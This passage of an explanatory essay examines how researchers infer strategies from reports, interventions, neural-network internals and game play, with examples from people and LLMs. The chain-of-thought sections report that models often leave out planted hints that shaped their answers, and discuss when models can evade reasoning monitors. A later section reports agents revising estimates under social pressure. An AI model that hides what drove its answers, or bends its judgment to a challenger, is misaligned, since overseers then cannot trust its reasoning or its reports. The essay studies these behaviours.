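Some experts deny outright that something influenced them. In an experiment described in The Transmitter, researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups equally. The students admitted this, but the agents largely insisted that they had relied on the property and their own judgement.

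Reports of influence can be roughly right. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), 240 people made investment decisions with advice from an AI. Less experienced investors reported feeling more influenced than experienced ones did, and their decisions also moved further towards the advice. This was an exploratory comparison of two groups, so it doesn't show that any one investor's report was accurate.

### Planted hints

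Chain of thought, the reasoning text that an LLM writes before its answer, resembles a think-aloud report because it comes before the choice. Researchers call it faithful to the extent that the written steps match the reasoning that produces the answer, a definition that *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) adopts. Because they can't easily observe that reasoning, researchers often introduce an influence on the answer themselves, much as Herdağdelen and colleagues did with their coin.

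In this test, the researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint added to the prompt, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. The researcher keeps the cases in which the model changes its answer to C and checks how often the written reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

An LLM's answers vary from run to run, so some changes to the hinted answer would have happened without the hint. Suppose a model first gives an answer other than the hinted one on 1,000 questions with four options each. When the hint is added, 200 answers change to the hinted option and 20 change to each of the other two options. About 20 of the 200 changes are therefore probably due to chance, which leaves about 180 that the hint caused. If the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint in 45 cases, the acknowledgment rate is 45/180 = 25%, compared with 45/200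 = 22.5% before the correction.

Chen and colleagues (2025) made a correction of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They tested six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it for brevity.

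These rates depend on the hint and the questions. *Lie to Me* (2026) discusses a comparison in which QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than similar models without extended reasoning. That comparison used only hints about the user's beliefs and only questions from one exam-style benchmark. The rates also depend on what the researcher counts as an acknowledgement. For example, a model that writes "the professor suggests C, but let me check" has mentioned the hint without saying that it affected the answer.

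Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may still have contributed to the answer. The hint may have led the model to look for an argument for C, and the model may then have relied on that argument, as some of the analysts may have relied on their agent's. A hint test can show that the text omits one cause of the answer, but it can't show that the text includes every cause, even if the model acknowledges every hint, because researchers can only check for influences they thought to plant.

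Asking opposite questions can expose unfaithful reasoning without a hint. A researcher might ask a model whether river A is longer than river B, and separately whether B is longer than A. If the model answers yes to both and supports each answer with a different argument, at least one argument probably didn't determine the model's answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* uses such inconsistencies as evidence, and concludes that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful but not entirely so.

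### Reasoning that the answer depends on

A person's think-aloud report can leave the decision unaffected, but an LLM's earlier text is part of the input for each new word it generates. Its chain of thought can therefore be part of the decision process, like sums on scrap paper, or it can accompany an answer the model would have given anyway. Researchers distinguish these cases by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes.

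Suppose a model works out how much a café earns from 17 teas at €3 and 24 coffees at €4. It writes that the teas come to 51 and the coffees to 96, and answers 147. The researcher can cut the text off after the tea total and make the model answer immediately. If it still says 147, it didn't need to write out the rest. The researcher can also change 96 to 86 and let the model continue from there. An answer of 137 shows that the model used the written figure. An answer of 147 is ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the figure or noticed the mistake and corrected it.

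A researcher can also paraphrase the text. If the same steps in different words lead to a different answer, the model was relying on something in the wording beyond its ordinary meaning. In all these tests, the researcher needs to rerun the model on the unaltered text to see how often the answer changes by chance.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) ran tests like these on Claude models. The models relied heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. A single faithfulness score for a model can therefore mislead. *Lie to Me* notes that faithfulness depends on the combination of the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

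Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that how much a model's written reasoning reveals depends on whether the model needs to write it to do the task. A model can follow a professor's hint without writing anything down, so it can easily leave the hint out. If following a hint takes a long calculation that the model can't do without writing out the steps, the calculation has to appear in the text. The low rates at which models mentioned hints in Chen and colleagues' study, which used simple hints, therefore don't show that models could hide this harder reasoning equally often.

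Even text that a model needs to solve a problem may not describe its reasoning. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small language models to write a row of dots before answering. With the dots, the models solved problems that they couldn't solve when answering immediately. The extra positions gave them room for more computation, but the dots didn't describe that computation.

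Conversely, the text may be accurate even if the model doesn't need it. A model that can add up the café's takings internally might use the same steps that it writes out. It might also use different ones, as researchers found when they compared a model's description of how it did an addition with its internal computation. Truncating the text can't distinguish these cases, since the answer stays the same in both.

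### Checking a report by intervention

A report is most useful as a source of hypotheses. Karl's remarks in the shop suggest that he compares only prices, so he should buy the cheaper phone D when it arrives. If he does, the report and the choice support the same account, and the choice, unlike a report, can't be a story he made up afterwards. If he stays with phone A, his remarks left something out.

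Researchers can check an AI agent's report in a similar way. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) studies AI analysts that read company documents and judge whether to buy or sell. In one call to the model, the researchers test whether it can state what a particular risk disclosure says. In separate calls, they measure the disclosure's influence on the decision as

*J*(disclosure) − average *J*(neutral text),

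where *J* is the model's judgement, and the average covers versions of the document with neutral text in place of the disclosure. Suppose a model rates the case for selling at 62 out of 100 with the disclosure, and at 60, 62 and 64 with three neutral replacements. The difference is zero, so the disclosure had no measurable effect on the rating, even if the model can recite it perfectly. Being able to state a disclosure is therefore no better evidence of use than opening a cell.

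*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) allows this kind of check on recent models. Agents made an estimate in an audit task, and a challenger then called it too high or too low. The researchers varied who the challenger was and ran 72 trials in each of eight settings. GPT-6 Astra never changed its estimate, Claude Opus 5.5 changed it in 11% of trials, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 72%. The agents that revised their estimates wrote as if the challenger's standing were a reason to rework the estimate rather than an order to obey.

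The interventions support only part of that account. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed its estimate significantly more in response to an external reviewer than to a control message, so the source mattered to it, but Claude Opus 5.5 showed no significant difference. In all seven settings where agents changed their estimates at all, it made a significant difference whether the challenger called the estimate too high or too low. An agent that worked the estimate out again from the same evidence should get about the same result either way, so these agents either treated the challenge itself as evidence about the right number or looked harder for reasons on the challenger's side.

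## Examining the computation inside a model or brain

The tests described so far change what an agent reads or writes. Researchers who have a neural network's files can also record and change the computation in between. A network turns its input into an answer through a series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's list.

The simplest use of activations is decoding, in which researchers train a probe, usually a small statistical model, to predict some fact from the activations. Suppose an AI agent reads a table of the phones in Ruth's shop and always buys the cheapest. A probe might predict every phone's camera rating from the agent's activations because the agent has read the ratings, even though they never affect what it buys. Successful decoding is therefore only weak evidence that an agent uses the information, just as opening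 a cell in Mouselab is only weak evidence that a person uses what is in it.

In *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026), the LLM Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct read records of controlled experiments and answered questions about what caused what. A linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of activations, recovered substantial information about the causal mechanism from the last layer. The researchers renamed everything in each condition, so the probe couldn't rely on familiar words. The information was therefore present in the activations, but the probe's success doesn't show that the model's answers depended on it.

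### Copying an intermediate total

To show that a network uses some information, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the answer changes as predicted. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher proposes that it adds the first two and then the third. The researcher has also found a group of activations that may hold the intermediate total. An interchange intervention tests the proposal in three steps:

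1. Run the network on 2 + 3 + 4. It answers 9, and the intermediate total should be 5.
2. Run it on 6 + 1 + 7. It answers 14, and the intermediate total should be 7. Save the group of activations.
3. Run it on 2 + 3 + 4 again, but overwrite the group with the saved activations.

If the proposal is right, the network should now add 7 and 4 and answer 11. Other possibilities lead to other answers.

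| What the copied activations hold | Answer after copying |
|---|---|
| Sum of the first two numbers | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| Sum of the last two numbers | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| First number | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
| Final answer | 14 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 9 |

One answer of 11 could be luck, so the researcher repeats the test with many pairs of sums. The share of answers that match the prediction is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Deleting the activations would be a cruder test, because a wrong answer would show that the network needed them but not what information they carried.

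A network may spread the intermediate total over many activations that also encode other information. Researchers then look for a mapping, a formula that converts the activations into separate quantities, so that they can swap one quantity and convert the result back into activations.

### Clock and pizza networks

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add numbers, with sums that wrap around at 59 as hours do at 12. Two of these networks used different procedures but both got every sum right, so no test item could distinguish them by their answers.

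Both networks represent the numbers as points spaced evenly around a circle. The clock procedure adds the angles of the two points, so on a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 gives 1. The pizza procedure finds the midpoint between the two points. The midpoints for all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint.

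A network gives each possible answer a score and picks the answer with the highest score. With a single circle, the clock procedure gives the correct answer the same score for every pair. The pizza procedure multiplies that score by the midpoint's distance from the centre, which on a 12-hour clock is

|cos(15° × (*a* − *b*))|.

On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 6 and 10 + 3 both equal 1, but the midpoint of the two numbers is 0.97 from the centre for the first pair and 0.26 for the second. A pizza network should therefore favour the correct answer almost four times as strongly for 7 + 6. The procedure fails for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre itself, which lies in no slice.

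The trained networks avoid such failures by using several circles on which the numbers have different spacings. Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from each network. One network's accuracy then fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers, as the pizza procedure predicts, while the other's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With single circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the first network's scores, while the clock formula explained about 75%.

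A network's design affected which procedure it learned. The first network gave both numbers constant weight, while the second used attention, a component that adjusts how much weight each part of the input gets. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, they found that the stronger it was, the more likely a network was to learn the clock rather than the pizza. Some networks may have combined the two. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, which means many must have used another procedure.

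*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks share a more abstract procedure. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to numbers at roughly regular intervals, such as every fourth number, and the groups together single out one answer. The two findings are compatible because the networks can share this procedure and still differ in how they carry it out.

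### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how a much larger network, the LLM Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds two-digit numbers. They looked for features, which are patterns of activation that respond to some recognisable property of the text. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is around 92. The other uses a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to determine that the sum ends in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

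When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. People learn this method at school, but it is not the one the researchers had traced in the model. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned separately how to add. Its report may therefore describe well how people add.

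The feature for 6 + 9 was also active when the model completed a citation of volume 36 of a journal. The publication year for this journal is 1959 plus the volume number, so the year should be 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature to find the last digit, because the intervention changed that digit to 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. It doesn't establish that the two paths are the whole process, since such traces leave out many active features. It also doesn't show how the model would add if it wrote out each step.

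### Reward learning in Llama 3 70B

Researchers can use the same approach to look for the quantities in a learning model. The slot-machine learner corrects its estimate by the difference between the latest payoff and the old estimate. In a task with several steps, a learner also has to consider what it can earn later. It can do so with the temporal difference error,

*δ* = *r* + *γ* × (best estimate at the next step) − (old estimate),

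where *r* is the immediate payoff and *γ* is the weight on later payoffs. Suppose a player goes left, earns nothing yet, and reaches a screen where the best option seems to be worth 4 points. If *γ* is 0.9 and the old estimate for going left was 2, the error is 0 + 3.6 − 2 = 1.6. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate rises to 2.8.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) looked for this error in Llama 3 70B. The model performed a simplified two-step task in which each choice always had the same result and only the second choice earned points. It often learned the best route within 30 rounds, while a smaller version with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance. A learning model that includes later payoffs fitted Llama 3 70B's choices better than one that includes only immediate payoffs.

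The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites Llama's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature in block 34 of 80 had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal difference error, and so accounted for about a third of the error's variation. This correlation alone would be weak evidence, because the researchers picked the best match from many features.

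They therefore switched off the feature by setting it to zero before each choice. Llama earned significantly less, and its choices fitted the learning model less well. Switching off the feature with the lowest correlation in the same block did not worsen the fit. In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of a program that was learning its way around a grid. Its accuracy fell significantly when the researchers switched off four features that tracked the error, but barely changed when they switched off four that did not.

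These results are good evidence that Llama used information in the features, but weaker evidence that it used that information as a temporal difference error, because switching off almost any useful part of a network could lower its score. The control helps only partly, since a feature unrelated to the error may also have no role in the task. A more specific test would copy the feature's activation from a run in which going left had earned more reward than expected into a run in which it had not. If the feature works like the error in the equation, Llama should then go left more often.

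### Brain scans, damage and stimulation

Like probes, brain scans show activity that accompanies a decision but not whether the decision depends on it. In 2006, the psychologist Russell Poldrack criticised a common way of interpreting scans, which he called reverse inference. A researcher might see activity during a task in a region that was also active in earlier studies of fear, and conclude that the participants were afraid.

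Bayes' theorem shows when this argument is strong:

*P*(fear | activity) = *P*(activity | fear) × *P*(fear) / *P*(activity).

Suppose the region is active in 80% of tasks that cause fear and 40% of tasks that don't, and that the researcher initially puts the probability of fear at 50%. Seeing the activity raises that probability to only 67%. If the region were active in just 5% of the tasks that don't cause fear, the probability would rise to 94%. The strength of the inference therefore depends on how rarely the region is active without fear, and many regions are active in many kinds of task.

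Brain damage provides a different kind of evidence, because it shows what people can no longer do without a particular brain region. In the 1990s, Antoine Bechara and colleagues gave the Iowa Gambling Task to patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region above the eyes. The patients kept drawing from the decks that lose money in the long run. An obvious interpretation was that they couldn't take future losses into account.

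Fellows and Farah tested this interpretation in 2005 by changing the task. In the usual version, the bad decks pay well at first, so players have to give up an early preference. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with damage to the same region did about as well as healthy people. Their difficulty therefore seems to lie in reversing a preference rather than in considering the future. Patients' results on the usual task had shown that the region mattered, but not which of these two abilities depended on it.

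Stimulation can come closer to an interchange intervention. In a 1990 experiment, Salzman, Britten and Newsome had monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. When they stimulated neurons that respond to one direction of movement, the monkeys chose that direction more often. A shift in a predicted direction suggests what information the neurons contribute, which a general decline in performance would not. Still, neuroscientists can't copy a precise pattern of activity from one trial to another, as researchers can in an artificial network, and they can rarely stimulate single neurons in people.

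### Matching a network to brain recordings

Many neuroscientists compare networks with brains by measuring how well a network's activations predict the responses of real neurons. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) asked whether a high score identifies the right architecture, meaning how a network's parts connect and compute. Networks with very different architectures had almost the same scores on recordings from most of the monkey visual areas studied. This could mean that the networks are equally good models of the brain, or that the scores are not sensitive enough to distinguish between them.

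Han and colleagues in effect ran a recovery test. They replaced the brain with a target network whose architecture they knew, then compared it with six candidates, one of which had the same architecture. For each artificial neuron in the target, they found the weighted sum of a candidate's activations that best predicted that neuron's responses to images.

The correct architecture was the best match for most layers. But for some layers of ResNet18, which has no feedback connections, the best match was CORnet-S, which has them. A neuroscientist who got this result from a brain area would wrongly conclude that the area relies on feedback. On a second measure, which compares the overall pattern of similarities between images, the correct architecture always scored highest, but some wrong ones came close.

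The test was easier than any real comparison because the recordings had no noise and the right answer was among the candidates. In a more realistic version, Han and colleagues left the target's exact architecture out of the candidates and tested only whether they could identify its broad family: convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, or transformers, which use attention. For many layers, the two families' average scores did not differ significantly.

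Better data could help, since the correct architecture stood out more when the researchers used natural images instead of textures and noise, and when they recorded every artificial neuron instead of a sample. But AlexNet, an older vision network, predicted the brain recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet trained from different random starting values, so there may be little room to identify the architecture by raising prediction scores. Han and colleagues suggest designing images on which the architectures should respond differently, the neural equivalent of diagnostic items.

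*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) reports a similar problem in a simulated zebrafish with a known neural circuit. An automated search found models that predicted ordinary test data very accurately but failed on new kinds of stimuli. Giving the search information about the circuit's structure helped it recover the mechanism. Anatomical information can therefore rule out models that can't be ruled out by their predictions alone.

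### Several explanations for one network

Even with complete access to a network, several explanations of its computation can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to let them check a huge number of explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check separately whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true, and accept either case.

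One way to explain a network starts by looking for a circuit, which the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as a graph of components that causally interact. Méloux and colleagues deleted parts of a network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still gave all the right answers. They then labelled each neuron in a circuit with a logical operation that fitted its activations. On average, a circuit had about 536 consistent sets of labels.

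The other approach starts with a procedure and looks for a place in the network that carries it out. The researchers tried only two procedures this way, but they found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each procedure. Many of these mappings place the same procedure in different neurons, so they don't all describe different ways of deciding. The more serious problem is that both procedures passed, because an observer who had tested only one would have accepted it.

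The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four operations.

These are toy networks, and a task with two true-or-false inputs has only four basic cases. More varied inputs should eliminate some explanations, just as more choices eliminate some strategies. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in LLMs, but they want anyone who expects this to show why. They also tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers.

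*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result. If the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions, any procedure that solves a task passes the interchange test on any network that solves it. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A complicated enough mapping can then work like a lookup table that contains, for each swap, activations that make the network give the predicted answer, so the mapping carries out the procedure rather than the network.

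Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name the recipient, Juana. The proposed procedure checks whether the giver is the first or second person named, then answers with the other name. With complicated mappings, the interchange intervention accuracy was 100% even for language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

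### Restricted mappings and new inputs

One reply to these results is to allow only simple mappings. Most researchers already use linear ones, in which each quantity is a weighted sum of activations. When Sutter and colleagues used linear mappings for the name task, accuracy came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and it rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance. With a linear mapping, most of the computation seems to happen in the network rather than in the mapping.

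This reply assumes that networks store the relevant information in a linear form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained LLM that stores a causally relevant variable in a non-linear form, but that small networks trained to repeat sequences do store information that way. In the name task, linear mappings sometimes gave a higher interchange accuracy than the model's ordinary accuracy, so the mapping itself may have learned part of the task. A useful control is to search for the same procedure in an untrained network. If that search also succeeds, finding the procedure in the trained network is only weak evidence that the network uses it.

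Another reply is to test the mapping on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names to find a complicated mapping and another set to test it, accuracy was low. A mapping that works like a lookup table has no entries for new names. The mappings did work on new sentences with familiar names, so the test inputs must differ from the old ones in whatever the mapping could have memorized, such as the names.

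Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic reply, that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Flanagan similarly tolerates different rules that fit the evidence equally well. This standard suits an engineer who wants to correct a model's errors, but researchers who want to know which of two procedures the network follows need interventions for which the procedures predict different results. In the sums above, for example, copying the same activations should give 11 under one procedure and 10 under another.

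An explanation that fails on new inputs may still be right about the inputs it came from. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from one variant of a task often reproduced a model's behaviour poorly on another variant, possibly because the model handled the new cases by a different mechanism. The paper therefore groups examples that the model processes similarly before looking for a circuit in each group. If an explanation passes its tests in one group, researchers still have to test it before extending it to the rest of the task.

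## Inferring strategies in games with other players

A slot machine's odds don't depend on the player's strategy. In a game with other players, the payoff also depends on what those players do. Suppose rock-paper-scissors pays 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Against an opponent who picks at random, every strategy averages 2/3 of a point per round, so a player who looks for patterns earns no more on average than one who always plays rock.

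The other players also affect which situations arise. A strategy for a repeated game specifies a move after every possible history, but a single game produces only one of them, so most of the strategy remains unseen. The unseen parts include some that would matter greatly with a different partner.

### A ten-round prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. In any single round, a player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the partner does, yet both players earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

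A player in a ten-round game might use one of three strategies. Always-cooperate ignores what the partner does. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects for the rest of the game. With a partner who always cooperates, all three cooperate in every round and earn 30, so an observer cannot use either the payoff or the choice record to tell them apart.

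Now suppose the partner follows a script and defects only in round 5. The table shows each player's moves and points.

| | Rounds 1–4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Rounds 7–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's move | cooperate | defect | cooperate | cooperate | |
| Always-cooperate | cooperate, 3 each | cooperate, 0 | cooperate, 3 | cooperate, 3 each | 27 |
| Tit-for-tat | cooperate, 3 each | cooperate, 0 | defect, 5 | cooperate, 3 each | 29 |
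| Grim trigger | cooperate, 3 each | cooperate, 0 | defect, 5 | defect, 5 each | 37 |

Grim trigger earns the most only because the scripted partner never retaliates. Suppose the partner instead plays tit-for-tat, except for the same defection in round 5. Grim trigger then earns 5 in round 6 but only 1 in each of the last four rounds, for a total of 21, which is now the lowest. A tit-for-tat player takes turns defecting with this partner and earns 27. Always-cooperate also earns 27, although its moves differ from tit-for-tat's in rounds 6, 8 and 10.

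A single scripted defection doesn't separate every pair of strategies. In this game, win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0. With the first scripted partner, it defects from round 6 onwards, like grim trigger. If the partner defects again in round 8, both players earn 1, so win-stay, lose-shift cooperates in round 9, while grim trigger keeps defecting.

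Even a strategy that depends only on the previous round needs five instructions, one for the opening move and one for each combination of the two players' last moves. A game in which both players always cooperate reveals two of them. The other three could each be "cooperate" or "defect", so eight such strategies would produce the same game.

Researchers can also ask players to specify a whole strategy in advance, including moves for situations that may never arise. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) cites studies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the strategies people specified were distributed similarly to those estimated from ordinary play. This supports using the method to describe a population, but it doesn't show that each person would play the strategy they specified, since the distributions can match even if individuals play different strategies from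 the ones they specified.

### Strategy-frequency estimation

In 2011, the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced a way to estimate how common each strategy is in a population. The researcher lists candidate strategies and assumes that a share *π*ₖ of people use strategy *k*, departing from it by mistake with probability *γ* in each round. The likelihood *P*ᵢₖ of person *i*'s record under strategy *k* depends on how many moves match, as it did for the phone customer's choices. The method then finds the shares and the error rate that maximise

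Σᵢ ln(Σₖ *π*ₖ*P*ᵢₖ).

Suppose the error rate is 0.1 and two players play ten rounds. One defects only in round 5, and the other responds by defecting only in round 6. Tit-for-tat predicts all ten of the second player's moves, for a likelihood of 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349. Always-cooperate predicts nine (0.039) and grim trigger six (0.00005), so this record favours tit-for-tat over always-cooperate by nine to one. If both players had cooperated throughout, all three strategies would have a likelihood of 0.349, and any division of the shares among them would fit equally well.

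The estimates also depend on the list of candidate strategies. Suppose a player punishes a defection for two rounds before cooperating again, but the list contains only the three above. Tit-for-tat predicts nine of this player's ten moves, so the method counts the player mostly as tit-for-tat and treats the second round of punishment as a mistake. Adding candidates can create a different problem, because a short record may fit several of them.

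Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, limited their list to six strategies partly for this reason. They had 234 people play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with an 80% chance of continuing after every round. Some people played against the LLM GPT-5.2 with no chat, one chat at the start of each game, or a chat before every round. Others played against another person and chatted before every round. The table gives the estimated share of people using each strategy.

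| Strategy | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, one chat | GPT-5.2, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5% | 12% | 21% | 8% |
| Two-round punishment | 0% | 8% | 21% | 5% |
| Rounds after a defection | 47% | 16% | 16% | 29% |

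The last row matters because every strategy on the list except "always defect" cooperates until someone defects. When people chatted with GPT-5.2, only about one round in six could help distinguish the cooperative strategies. Even fewer rounds could help distinguish some pairs. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger, for example, respond identically to a partner who keeps defecting, and differ only if the partner cooperates again.

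Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people who could chat every round tended to reciprocate with a person but cooperate unconditionally with the AI. The first half of this conclusion has better support, because the share for tit-for-tat differed significantly between the two groups, while the difference for always-cooperate did not reach significance (*p* = 0.062). Among people playing the AI, strategies that punish defection also had a combined estimated share of 54%, so unconditional cooperation was the most common single strategy but not the majority. Anwar and Georgalos acknowledge that the estimates identify strategies consistent with how people played and don't establish what they would have done after other histories.

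The same caution applies to GPT-5.2. Its estimated share of tit-for-tat was 90% without chat but 47% with one chat, where grim trigger accounted for another 43%. Yet the model opened with cooperation in at least about 90% of games in every condition. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the shift in estimated strategies to differences in how people treated the model, not to a change in the model itself. Researchers could test this by giving GPT-5.2 the same scripted partner in each condition.

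### Cooperation as the stakes change

Multiplying every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by the same positive number leaves the strategic problem unchanged, so an agent that cares only about the payoffs should make the same choices. Han, Huynh and colleagues used this prediction to test five LLMs in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026). Each model played ten-round games against a copy of itself, trying to minimise penalties that were 0, 2, 6 or 10 in the basic version. The researchers multiplied these penalties by each of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and ran 10,000 games in total.

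| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

For all five models, the gap between the highest and lowest of the ten rates was larger than chance would explain, according to a test that shuffled the factors among the games. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary sizes, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as penalties grew. The average rate across all five models varied by only 15 percentage points, partly because changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

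Han and colleagues found the biggest changes at the small end of the payoff scale, which may be why *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found no qualitative effect from multiplying the payoffs of its own prisoner's dilemma by 3 or 10. A test that only increases payoffs could miss most of these changes.

The instructions also had different effects at different scales. Each player received one of two instructions, "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more under the selfish instruction, but at larger scales Claude and Gemini cooperated more under the cooperative one. The experiment can't identify the cause. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation, so a model might take "cooperative" to mean helping the interrogator, but that wouldn't explain why the effect depends on the size of the penalties.

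Han and colleagues compared each player's ten moves with four rules (always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay/lose-shift) instead of using strategy-frequency estimation. Most records matched none of the rules exactly, and a neural network trained on simulated games then chose the closest one. About 95% of the tit-for-tat labels came from records that no rule matched exactly, so an increase in these labels is poor evidence that a model began to play tit-for-tat. The researchers themselves take a label to mean only that the moves resemble the rule.

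A simpler method, which doesn't need a list of strategies, is to compare how often a model cooperates after different moves. If it cooperates 70% of the time after its partner cooperates and 50% after its partner defects, the partner's last move has an effect of 20 percentage points. Researchers can calculate the effect of the model's own last move in the same way. For all five models, the model's own last move had the larger effect, whereas tit-for-tat depends only on the partner's last move. But each model played only against itself, so these results don't show how any of them would treat a partner that behaves differently.

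### Bargaining over coloured chips

Players can also reach the same payoff by dividing the gains from trade differently. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people with LLMs and Bayesian agents in a trading game.

Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. Players take turns proposing trades, nine in all, and the other two accept or refuse. A player's payoff is the increase in the value of their chips. The researchers repeated the human games, using the same starting values, with groups made up entirely of one LLM or entirely of Bayesian agents.

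The Bayesian agents are programs with a known decision process. Each one assigns probabilities to the other players' possible values, rules out values that conflict with the trades those players accept or refuse, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. The table shows the average gain of each kind of group, as a share of the highest possible total.

| Group | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
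|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

Only GPT-4o achieved totals comparable to people's, although the study's abstract says that LLMs did. Even for GPT-4o, the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish equality. With two colours, GPT-4o led people by 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 22 if the two sets of games are treated as independent.

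People usually proposed trades with roughly equal numbers of chips on each side. LLMs often offered more chips than they requested. Other LLMs usually accepted these proposals, but the proposers gained little from them. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered and were often refused.

A trade between two players shows how such different approaches can produce the same total. Suppose Ann values a blue chip at $0.20, Ben values one at $0.90, and both value a green chip at $0.50. If Ann gives Ben four blue chips for four green ones, she gains $1.20 and he gains $1.60. If she asks for only two green chips, she gains $0.20 and he gains $2.60. The total gain is $2.80 in both cases, because it depends on who ends up with the blue chips and not on how many green chips Ben pays for them.

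In a group of identical LLMs, a player who gives away most of the gains as a proposer can get similarly generous offers from the others. The same player could do much worse with less generous partners. The study never put people, LLMs and Bayesian agents in the same group, so we can't infer from its totals how much GPT-4o would earn in a negotiation with a person.

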